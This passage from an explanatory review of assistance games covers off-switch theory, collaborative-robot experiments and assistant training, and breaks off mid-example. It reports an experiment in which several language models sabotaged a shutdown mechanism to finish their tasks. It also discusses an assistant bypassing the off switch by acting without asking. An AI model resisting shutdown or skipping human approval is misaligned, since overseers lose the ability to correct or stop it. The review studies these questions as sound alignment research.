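The cook may know best what she wants, but the robot may know more about the situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

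| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Agreeing gives an average result of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Over all four cases the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her interests exactly, the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

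If either the user or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues found cases where the assistant asks less often when the user knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new kinds of code, the assistant always asks before running the code when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one kind without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. This is because she can now infer from its question which kind of code it has, and she knows enough to refuse in the one case where she would have lost 5.

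In the original file game, the assistant can easily fix this by saying which kind of code it has. The user can then approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. If the assistant reports everything it knows, it can always safely leave every decision to her. Partial reports may not make this safe, and in some games, allowing one extra message makes an assistant that always asked hardly ever ask. A very capable system might know far more than it could tell anyone in a reasonable time, so its reports might have to be partial.

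In all these games the user gains on average when the assistant asks less. But an assistant that acts for her benefit without asking looks the same, at that moment, as one with the wrong objective. A guarantee that a machine will accept shutdown may therefore need strong assumptions about what each side can see. *Human Control* (2023) proves one such guarantee by assuming, among other things, that the machine knows what the human has observed and that she never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.

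### Preferences that people can't rank

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. They criticize an earlier version of the off-switch game, from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), because it treats an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. In their own version, first published in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), people reason well, within limits, and the robot learns what they want from their choices. If people make mistakes, the robot stays under their supervision only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about their preferences. A single best guess is not enough, for the same reason that the robot in the last row of the earlier table has no use for its user's opinion.

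Their second requirement is that the robot allow for incomplete preferences. People sometimes can't rank two options, which is different from liking them equally. A cook might be unable to compare a dinner her mother used to make with one that is better for her heart. If a robot makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options treats her inconsistency as carelessness. If it concluded that she also gets 40% of her decisions about the off switch wrong, it would value waiting in the stock example at 7 − 11.5 × 0.4 = 2.4 and pour the stock away without asking. Letting her say that she can't choose avoids this mistake.

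The third requirement concerns shutdown. If a designer gives the robot a reward of 100 for obeying a command to stop, the robot will still refuse whenever it estimates that continuing is worth more than 100, and a larger reward only raises that threshold. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. Then no gain on the task can justify ignoring the command. The priority applies only when the user has asked for shutdown, so the robot has no reason to switch itself off at other times.

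This is closer to Carey's hard-coded switch than to the original off-switch game. Someone has to build the priority in because it is hard to learn from examples of people's choices, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also has to cover attempts to prevent the command from arriving, or a robot could satisfy it by blocking every command.

### Whether anyone builds systems this way

No widely used AI system appears to work like the robots in these games. Language models usually learn people's preferences through RLHF, which, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, forces people to rank answers they may find impossible to compare. The reward model typically gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty, so the language model has no such uncertainty to make it defer.

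In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that the paper describes, a language model had several tasks to complete and learned during the first that starting the next would trigger its shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. The experiment doesn't test the theory of the off-switch game, because nobody had trained these 2025 models to be uncertain about their user's objective.

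Nobody has shown how to reliably give a machine this uncertainty with current methods. As Astral Codex Ten explains, training a neural network offers no obvious place to insert a belief about what the user wants. Russell objected that this applies only to systems made entirely by deep learning. AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network with a conventional search program that people wrote and understand, and future systems might hold their beliefs about the user in a similar conventional program. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems can pursue a clearly defined goal, such as winning at Go. He doubts that anyone knows how to give them a goal in the outside world, where a program receives only sensor data and could produce the right camera image without doing what the user wants.

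## What experiments with collaborative robots have shown

Collaborative robots, which share a task and a workspace with people, let researchers test ideas about value alignment on real people. For example, a robot that hands tools to a mechanic pursues a goal in the outside world using only sensor data, and everyone in the room can see whether it brings the right tool.

### Why robots make a good test

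Objectives in robotics are concrete, such as keeping a cup upright or assembling a chair with all its bolts, so experimenters can measure how far a robot fell short. People also show what they want by moving. Someone who reaches for a screwdriver, for example, gives the robot useful evidence of her goal without stopping to explain it.

A collaborative robot has a second or two to respond, so a planner that takes minutes over each decision is useless, however good the result. Mistakes can also be physical. If a person and the robot reach for the same plate, the arm may hit the person's hand, so the person notices errors that they might overlook in a log.

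Fisac and colleagues predict that robots that coordinate better with their users will help to solve value alignment in general. They see the two problems as linked. In the short term, robots have to work out what their users intend and prefer, or they will get in the way. In the long term, the benefits of highly autonomous AI depend on whether it correctly adopts human values. Part of their reasoning is that people naturally attribute beliefs and intentions to robots, which makes people willing to teach them.

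The prediction is hard to test directly, because a laboratory task leaves out much of what makes the general problem difficult. The task usually has a handful of possible goals, lasts a few minutes and involves a person who can grab the robot's arm. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, because a method that can't learn how someone wants her coffee mug carried is unlikely to learn a harder objective. The ChefWorld and block-building results came from experiments with simulated people, so they couldn't reveal failures of this kind.

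### Guessing where someone is heading

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether a robot helps more if it predicts its partner's next move. In an online experiment, 196 people each controlled an on-screen figure and worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some tasks alone, but others needed both partners in the same place at once. Participants clicked on a task to send their figure to it. The two partners couldn't talk to each other.

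Everyone worked with three robots:

- The fixed robot made one plan for the team and changed it only when it no longer worked.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the software told the predictive robot which task the person had clicked on. For the other half, the robot had to infer the task from the figure's movement. It assumed that people are noisily rational and so usually move closer to the task they have chosen.

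Suppose there are two tasks, one to the left and one to the right, and people step towards the one they want 73% of the time. If the robot starts by treating both as equally likely, one step to the left raises the probability of the left-hand task to 73%, two steps raise it to 88% and three to 95%. If a person who wants the left-hand task first steps to the right, the robot judges the wrong task more likely, and it then takes two steps to the left to raise the probability of the left-hand task to 73%. Liu and colleagues made the figure travel in curves so that the robot would sometimes make this mistake.

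The table compares each robot with the reactive one. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the robot could do 39 tasks alone.

| Robot | Time to finish | Tasks the robot did alone | Participants' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 seconds slower | 1.2 fewer | 0.72 lower |
| Predictive, infers the task | 0.47 seconds faster | 4.0 more | 0.91 higher |
| Predictive, knows the task | 0.69 seconds faster | 2.3 more | 1.44 higher |

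The robot that had to infer the task guessed wrong about 27% of the time, and up to 41% in some layouts. It still saved about two thirds as much time as a robot that was told the task. Its errors did little harm because it revised its guess at every step, so it headed towards the wrong circle only briefly.

The number of tasks a robot completes is a less reliable sign of good help. The robot that had to infer the person's goal completed more tasks than the robot that already knew it, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the inferring robot sometimes guessed wrong and did a different task. The size of the time savings may not be typical either, because they chose layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform very differently.

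The experiment tested only part of value alignment. The robot was given the overall objective of finishing quickly and had to infer only the next step. The figure followed a preset curve, so participants couldn't make their intentions clearer by exaggerating a movement, as the teachers in the tile experiment had. Liu and colleagues add that workers in factories with a fixed schedule prefer a robot that takes the lead and gives them instructions to one that predicts their actions.

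### Learning from a push

If a robot carries a mug too high above the table, the person next to it may push its arm down. Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to hold it down as it crosses the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

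As in an assistance game, the person knows the objective and the robot doesn't. The reward is

θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖²

where φ lists measurable features of the movement, such as the mug's height, and θ says how much each one matters to her. The second term is a cost for her effort: u_H is the force that she applies and λ sets how much it counts. Solving this problem exactly would take far too long while the arm is moving, so the robot uses a shortcut:

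1. It takes the push and works out the whole path that she probably wanted, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. It changes the weights in favour of the features that the bent path has more of.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

In symbols, the third step is

θ_new = θ_old + α × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

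where ξ_R is the robot's planned path, ξ_H is the path that the person seems to want, Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push.

For example, suppose the robot measures the mug's height at ten points along its path. The planned path is 40 cm high at each point, for a total of 4 metres, and the push lowers the total to 3.2 metres. If the weight on height was 0 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 4) = −0.4. Each metre of total height now reduces a path's score by 0.4, so the robot plans a lower path, as far as the other features allow. If the mug is still too high, she can push again.

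Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with a seven-jointed robot arm that had to keep a cup upright, carry it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. The arm began each task with the wrong objective. Participants corrected it by hand, once with learning switched on and once with the ordinary spring-like response. In all three tasks, learning significantly reduced the effort and time they spent pushing the arm during the 15-second movement.

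Bajcsy and colleagues had no way to check what each participant wanted, so they chose the objective for them. They demonstrated the right movement and asked participants to get the robot to do it with as little pushing as possible. This made success measurable, but it left out people who are unsure what they want or who change their minds halfway.

The shortcut also removes most of the uncertainty from the robot's reasoning. The robot keeps a single best guess about θ instead of a probability distribution, and it never acts to learn more. According to the off-switch game argument, a robot with one fixed guess has no reason to let a person overrule it. This arm accepts correction anyway, because its motor controller gives way to a push whatever the weights are. In that respect it resembles Carey's separate shutdown module more than a robot that defers because it is unsure.

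People don't push precisely, either. If the push that lowers the mug also brings it closer to the laptop, by a total of 0.2 metres along the path, the same rule changes the weight on distance from the laptop by 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The robot would learn to prefer being near the laptop, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They made the robot learn more efficiently by reducing this effect, and they report that learning from physical corrections improved both task performance and people's satisfaction.

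### When no known objective explains the push

A robot can learn the wrong objective from even a precise push if it has no feature for what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot away because it is too close to her, when the robot doesn't represent its distance from people.

Suppose the robot considers only two explanations for a push: the user wants the mug lower, or she wants it further from the laptop. Her push is mostly sideways, which would be an odd way to achieve either. Someone who wanted the mug lower would push like that 2% of the time, and someone who wanted it further from the laptop would do so 1% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely before the push, the probability that she wants the mug lower is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 67%, by Bayes' rule.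 If she pushes the same way two more times because the robot hasn't moved away, the probability rises to 89%.

Neither explanation fits, but the calculation only compares them with each other. Bobu and colleagues point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot assumes that one of its candidate objectives is correct and only estimates which one. This is a small, physical version of the case that Russell conceded to Yudkowsky, where the right objective starts with a probability of zero.

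A robot can protect itself by allowing for an unknown reason. Give "something else" a starting probability of 10% and split the rest equally between the two known objectives. If a person with some other reason could push in any of ten directions, she would push in this one 10% of the time:

lower: 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009

laptop: 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045

something else: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The probability of "something else" rises from 10% to 43% after one push and to 82% after two. Repeating the push now lowers the robot's confidence in its list instead of raising its confidence in the wrong answer.

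Bobu and colleagues built a robot that estimates in real time how relevant a person's physical correction is to the objectives it can represent. If the correction isn't a good way to achieve any of them, the robot changes its objective less. In a user study with a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations, so that a robot can also estimate how well those objectives explain a complete movement that someone shows it.

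Like the test that Milli and colleagues applied to a robot's first ten orders, this check shows that something is missing but not what. The arm won't mistakenly learn to lower the mug, but it won't learn to keep its distance from her either, so she has to keep pushing until someone adds the missing feature. Even when nothing is missing, a cautious robot will learn more slowly from clumsy people, because a clumsy push towards a familiar objective can look just like a well-aimed push towards an unfamiliar one.

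### Scouts that explain themselves

A person can correct a robot better if she knows what it has already learned. In Yuan and colleagues' scout game, a human commander accepts or rejects plans from three simulated robots that must infer her priorities. The researchers randomly assigned 135 people to three groups of 45. One group saw only the scouts' plans. Another also saw a short reason for each plan, for instance that it was among the fastest routes. The third saw a fuller explanation, which included what the plan would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing.

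The scouts learned in the same way in every group. They assumed that a plan the commander accepted fitted her priorities better than one she rejected. They also assumed that she was teaching them and would therefore choose the combination of answers that brought their estimate of her priorities closest to the truth.

Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The scouts averaged 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. If we ignore ties, this means they put 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. By a quarter of the way through the game, the groups with explanations were clearly ahead of the group without. The difference between short and full explanations wasn't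 statistically significant.

Since only the explanations differed, the improvement must have come from the people, who gave more useful answers when they could see why a scout had proposed its plan. This is stronger evidence than most work on teaching provides, because real people were randomly assigned to groups and interacted with the learner itself.

The participants also had to estimate what the scouts believed. People who saw only plans did not get better at this during the game, so watching a robot act wasn't enough to reveal what it was trying to do. Full explanations helped most, but people who saw them didn't give the scouts significantly better feedback than people who saw short ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people given full explanations may have had too much to take in, or that they couldn't use what they knew in the game. With three plans to accept or reject, there are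 only eight possible answers in each round.

Explanations made no measurable difference to how much people trusted the scouts. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them. People in the first group trusted their scouts about as much as others did, even though those scouts had learned much less of what they wanted. At least in tasks where serious mistakes are unlikely, a user's trust is weak evidence that a robot has learned her objective.

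The rankings don't measure how much the misunderstandings harmed the missions. In four of the seven missions, one goal mattered far more than the others, so a scout could do well by identifying that goal, even if it ranked the other three in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues did not test how better alignment affects the missions, leaving that for later work.

### A newer method without real partners

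Some recent work on collaborative robots still involves no human participants. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the solution by Fisac and colleagues, which assumes that the cook can tell what the robot believes. In the new version, she has to estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions.

She does this with a particle filter, which keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. If the robot fetches spinach, guesses in which it is nearly sure she wants soup become less likely, so the filter drops most of them and copies the ones that predicted spinach. After several moves, the remaining guesses give her a rough estimate of what the robot thinks she wants, and she can choose her next action to correct the robot's belief.

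Li and colleagues tested their method in ChefWorld, a cooking task, and in a grid where two agents collect rewards. In both, the "human" was a program that makes noisily rational choices. The robot ended with a more accurate belief about the objective than it did with three older methods, and earned more reward in the larger versions of the cooking task. But the simulated human also changed with the method, taking the robot's actions into account only when the method was designed for a human who does so. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the robot and how much from the simulated human.

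The number of steps is another reason for caution. With β = 10, the person's picture of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 steps, which is far more than a cook would take to show a robot what meal to prepare. With β = 5 it took about 140 steps, with β = 1 about 260, and with β = 0.5 it never settled. An accurate picture also didn't guarantee that the robot learned the right objective. The robot did better at β = 5 than at β = 10, which Li and colleagues attribute to very rational people being worse teachers. In the calculations by Fisac and colleagues, by contrast, the perfectly rational cook was the most successful. Li and colleagues averaged only ten runs for each result, so the difference between β = 5 and β = 10 could also be chance.

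### Robots that learn by copying

The robots described so far all had an explicit list of goals or features. Newer robots often rely on large neural networks without such a list. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*. They found that the research is largely exploratory, and that the studies use so many different set-ups and measures that their results are hard to compare.

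A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train it to copy demonstrations, so it has no reward function to revise and no explicit belief about what the user wants. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such a model can work with a person who gives it no commands. For each task, the model learned from 100 sessions in which one person controlled a robot arm remotely while another sat at the table and assembled something.

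In one task, a person builds a small chair, starting with either the seat or the back, and the robot has to see which she has chosen and bring the right screwdriver and bolts. A vision-language-action (VLA) model called π0.5, which had already been trained on many other robot tasks, finished all ten chairs with a partner it had never seen. A model trained only on the chair task finished half of them, because it had learned to handle only one of the two orders.

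π0.5's earlier training helped it more with objects than with people. In a longer task, assembling a radio, it made no errors in handling parts after 20 demonstrations, but needed up to 60 to hand things over reliably. Xu and colleagues suspect that its earlier training included no collaboration with people. If so, even a very capable robot may have to learn from scratch how to work with a partner.

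### Why the robot moves too soon

Even with 100 demonstrations, the robot sometimes held out a tool before the person was ready for it. Xu and colleagues traced this to how VLAs plan. Each time the robot observes the scene, the model produces a chunk of actions, in this case 16, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it observes the scene again. The number it carries out is called the execution horizon.

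Suppose that in a demonstration the robot waits for 50 steps, the person holds out her hand, and the operator controlling the arm responds by starting the handover. Each training example pairs a camera image with the next 16 recorded actions. For most of the wait, those actions are all waiting, but for the last 15 steps they include the start of the handover, while the image still shows her at work. The model therefore learns that a scene in which it should wait is sometimes followed by movement towards her. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

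A shorter horizon reduces the problem, because the robot looks again before it reaches the misplaced movement. If it carries out only four actions at a time, 3 of the 50 waiting steps lead to a movement that comes too early, compared with 11 for a horizon of 12. Shortening the horizon can't remove the problem, because some chunks cross the boundary within their first few actions. Very short horizons also make the arm jerky. Developers introduced chunks to fix the opposite problem, in which a robot that has learned to pause never starts moving again.

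A long wait gives the robot many chances to go wrong. Xu and colleagues ran the robot at 15 actions a second, 1.5 times the speed of the demonstrations. With a horizon of 12 actions, it produces a new chunk about every 0.8 seconds, or about 375 chunks in five minutes, so even a small chance of leaving too soon at each chunk accumulates over the wait.

### Steering it towards waiting

Their remedy changes how the robot chooses among chunks, without any new training. The software first finds the places where the robot's hand tended to wait in the demonstrations. When the hand is near one of these, the model produces 16 candidate chunks instead of one, and the software favours those that stay close:

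P_steered(chunk) ∝ P_model(chunk) × e^(λ × r(chunk))

The score r is near 1 for a chunk that stays at the waiting place and near 0 for one that leaves. With λ = 2, as in the experiments, a chunk that stays gets up to e² (about 7.4) times the weight of an equally likely one that leaves. The software carries out the candidate with the highest score and pulls the robot's hand slightly back towards the waiting place, in case small errors make it drift. Once the person holds out her hand, the model should produce few chunks that stay, so the robot can leave.

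Steering makes the robot wait by default, but doesn't improve its ability to recognize when someone is ready. Waiting is sensible when handing over a screwdriver a moment late is better than pushing one at someone who is busy. Steering added only a small delay. Over 50 handovers, the robot took 0.40 seconds to react with steering and 0.29 seconds without it.

In a test on the radio task, the robot held a part for five minutes beside a person who never asked for it. With a horizon of 12, it made an average of seven premature handovers without steering and none with steering. But this test had only two trials per condition, and a larger one with eight trials per condition had different results. The table shows the average number of premature handovers in five minutes.

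| Execution horizon | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 actions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 actions | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 actions | 2.8 | 0.0 |

In the first test, steering reduced the number of times the robot started too soon from seven to zero at a horizon of 12. In the larger test, the robot rarely started too soon at that horizon even without steering, and steering made a large difference only at 16. How much steering helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the horizon. The person in these trials sat still with both hands on the table. Xu and colleagues noticed that the robot started too soon more often when people moved around, so early starts may be more common in ordinary work than in these trials.

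### Faster work and more bumped hands

Sixteen people then assembled the radio twice, once with a robot that used a horizon of 4 and once with a steered robot that used a horizon of 12. Neither robot made a premature handover. With the longer horizon, people finished significantly faster and the robot had fewer failures that required someone to reset it. It made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp a part again, but recovered from them quickly.

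Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the steered robot, often because it was smoother and faster, while the other five found the short-horizon robot more accurate. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 21% of the time. The questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork showed no significant difference between the robots, and both scored below average for usability. Xu and colleagues think this may be because each robot failed about once per session.

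The study compares two complete robots, so it can't show what steering contributed by itself. Xu and colleagues left out a robot with a horizon of 12 and no steering because it had made premature handovers in earlier tests. The gains in speed and reliability could come from the longer horizon, and steering may only have made that horizon acceptable to use.

The robot with the longer horizon bumped people's hands eight times, an average of 0.5 times per person, compared with once, or 0.06 times per person, for the robot with the shorter horizon. Steering is unlikely to be the cause, since it is switched off away from the waiting places and seven of the eight collisions happened there. The longer horizon is a more likely cause. At 15 actions a second, a robot that carries out 12 actions at a time can go 0.8 seconds without a new observation, compared with 0.27 seconds for one that carries out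 four. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 40 cm in the longer gap and 13 cm in the shorter one.

Most of the collisions were light touches, nobody was hurt, and no one said in the interviews that the collisions made them uncomfortable. They tended to happen when people held their hands near the edge of the camera's view and higher than the people in the demonstrations had. Xu and colleagues think that demonstrations with hands in more positions, or clearer guidance about where to hold them, might have prevented most of the collisions.

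## From a few possible goals to very many, and from robots to software assistants

The cook in ChefWorld wanted one of a few recipes, but someone using a software assistant could want almost anything. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to play an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier games had fewer than 20. They also proposed training language models the same way. Several groups have since tried parts of that idea, and their results suggest the number of goals is only one difficulty.

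### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees everything except the plan, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds. Both players receive +1 for a change that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 for one that takes it further away.

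The plans came from houses that people had designed for an earlier study. Real houses have regular shapes, so it is possible to guess the rest of a house from a part of it. Some help also requires very little guessing. Once the person has outlined the foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof.

No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the assistant predicts what belongs at each location, which takes only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. This loses some information. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all brick, the assistant can only record a 50% chance of each at every wall location, which would also fit walls that mix the two. But when the person places the first stone, the assistant can raise the probability of stone in the rest of the walls.

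### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. The assistant trained with a simulated player that had learned to build by imitating real players.

The assistant learned to build little or nothing. If a block it places is right with probability p, its average reward for placing it is

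p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The average reward per block is negative when p, the probability that the assistant is right, is below 50%. An untrained assistant that is right 10% of the time loses an average of 0.8 per block, while one that does nothing loses nothing. Once the assistant stops building, it also stops finding out which guesses would have been right.

The shared reward makes learning even harder. If the person places three correct blocks just after the assistant places a wrong one, the total is +2, and the algorithm has to work out over many games that the assistant's block was a mistake. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant a reason to keep the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

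### Predicting the plan separately from acting on it

The AssistanceZero algorithm extends the chess program AlphaZero, which looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves. It can do this because the rules of chess determine the result of each one. In the building game, the result of a move depends on the hidden plan and on what the person does next. The new algorithm therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

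1. the actions the assistant should consider
2. the return it can expect from the present situation
3. the block that belongs at each location
4. the person's next action

The first two outputs come from AlphaZero. The search also needs a reward and a reply for each move it considers, so it estimates the reward from the third output and draws a likely reply from the fourth. If the network gives an 80% probability to wood at an empty location, placing wood there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

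Each output has its own training signal. After each practice game, the algorithm compares the predicted plan with the true one, location by location, so the assistant can learn to predict houses even when it isn't building anything. This requires the true plan, which is available in a simulation but not when a real user has an unrecorded plan in mind.

The table shows results on houses that the assistant had not seen in training, with the same simulated person throughout.

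| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Blocks the person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, first version | 0% | 203 |
| PPO, best version | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The trained assistant did equally well with the search switched off and the network choosing actions directly, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computing time during the game. But a version without memory built nothing useful, presumably because the person's sequence of actions reveals things that the finished part of a house doesn't show.

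### Which model of the person to train with

The researchers then compared eight models of the person. Two learned to maximize reward, three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with search. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people. The table shows both reward-maximizing models and the best model from each of the other two types.

| Model of the person | Prediction error on real players' actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
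|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximizing, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000.

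The PPO model included some randomness to approximate the noisily rational person assumed in much of the research on assistance games, but it still predicted people less accurately than any of the other models. It built far faster than they did and gave many of their ordinary moves almost no probability. An assistant that relies on such a model can misinterpret those moves, much as the robot arm misinterpreted a push that fitted none of its objectives. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models also did worst when the researchers paired them with the other simulated people.

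Pure imitation had the opposite fault. It predicted single actions well but finished much less of the house than people did, because its small errors built up over a game. Adding search corrected most of this shortfall with little loss of accuracy, and the researchers used a model that combined imitation and search to train their final assistant.

### Simulated partners and real ones

With this more realistic partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers compared it with two assistants trained the way developers begin training language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted only when it was confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other started from the same model, then learned to copy an expert human assistant. These two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, respectively,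 and saved the person about five actions.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in the real game, first for practice and then, in varying order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the one that copied an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The way it learned from corrections impressed several of them. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

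The researchers did not train an assistant with RLHF, so the study lacks the most important comparison. They explain that evaluators would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They also argue that language models trained to copy good examples often perform nearly as well as those trained with RLHF. But their copying assistant had only nine games with an expert to learn from, while the new one could practise with a simulated person indefinitely. The study is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, but much weaker evidence that they work better than RLHF.

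### Conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could apply to language models. The players' actions would be messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden objective would be a written description of a task, or a set of tests that code has to pass. One language model would play the user, ideally after training on real conversations, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

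They expect two benefits. An assistant rewarded at the end of the conversation has a reason to ask questions at the start. It would also gain less from deceiving the user, because the judge would compare the result with the task description. If the code has to pass tests the user never sees, the assistant should look for bugs she wouldn't notice.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model in much this way, although they didn't present it as an assistance game. They note that RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, so a clarifying question earns little reward because it doesn't complete any of the task. Their method simulates the next few turns after each possible reply and scores where the conversation leads. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that she wanted common words removed, and the final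 program was wrong. The trained model asked her first and wrote the correct program.

In a study where 201 people each wrote documents with one of three assistants, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%, so some of the gain came from asking more often in general, even when the question was clear. One participant complained that it asked for information she had already given.

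Learning from the outcome of a whole conversation also has some of the difficulty PPO had in Minecraft. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that learning is inefficient when the only reward comes at the end and users are unpredictable. Its method derives a separate reward for each turn.

### The simulated user matters again

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much an assistant's training depends on the model that plays the user. They trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots.

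They then asked 283 people to compare the assistants' replies side by side while working on a piece of writing. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time.

The role-playing user was too cooperative, and its messages were too clear. The assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 with that same user, but 72.9 with the realistic one. The assistant trained with the realistic user scored 88.7 with the role-playing user and 82.5 with the realistic one. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have thought the two assistants equally good. Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't significantly help, but using a larger version of the realistic user did.

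This agrees with the Minecraft result that a model based on human data makes a better training partner than an idealized one. It fits less well with the result from Wu and colleagues, whose simulated user was also role-playing and whose assistant still did better with real people. They instructed their simulated user to include typical human behaviour, and the two studies used different assistants, rewards and measures of success. Role-playing users may therefore be enough in some cases. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tries to make training harder in another way, leaving the simulated user unchanged but passing only part of each reply to the assistant.

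### When a question is worth asking

Asking more questions isn't always better. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat conversation as an assistance game and calculate whether each question is worth asking.

Suppose an assistant is ordering milk and is 70% sure that the user wants dairy milk and 30% sure that she wants oat milk. The right milk is worth 1 and the wrong milk 0. If reading and answering a question costs her 0.1, the assistant compares:

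order dairy now: 0.7

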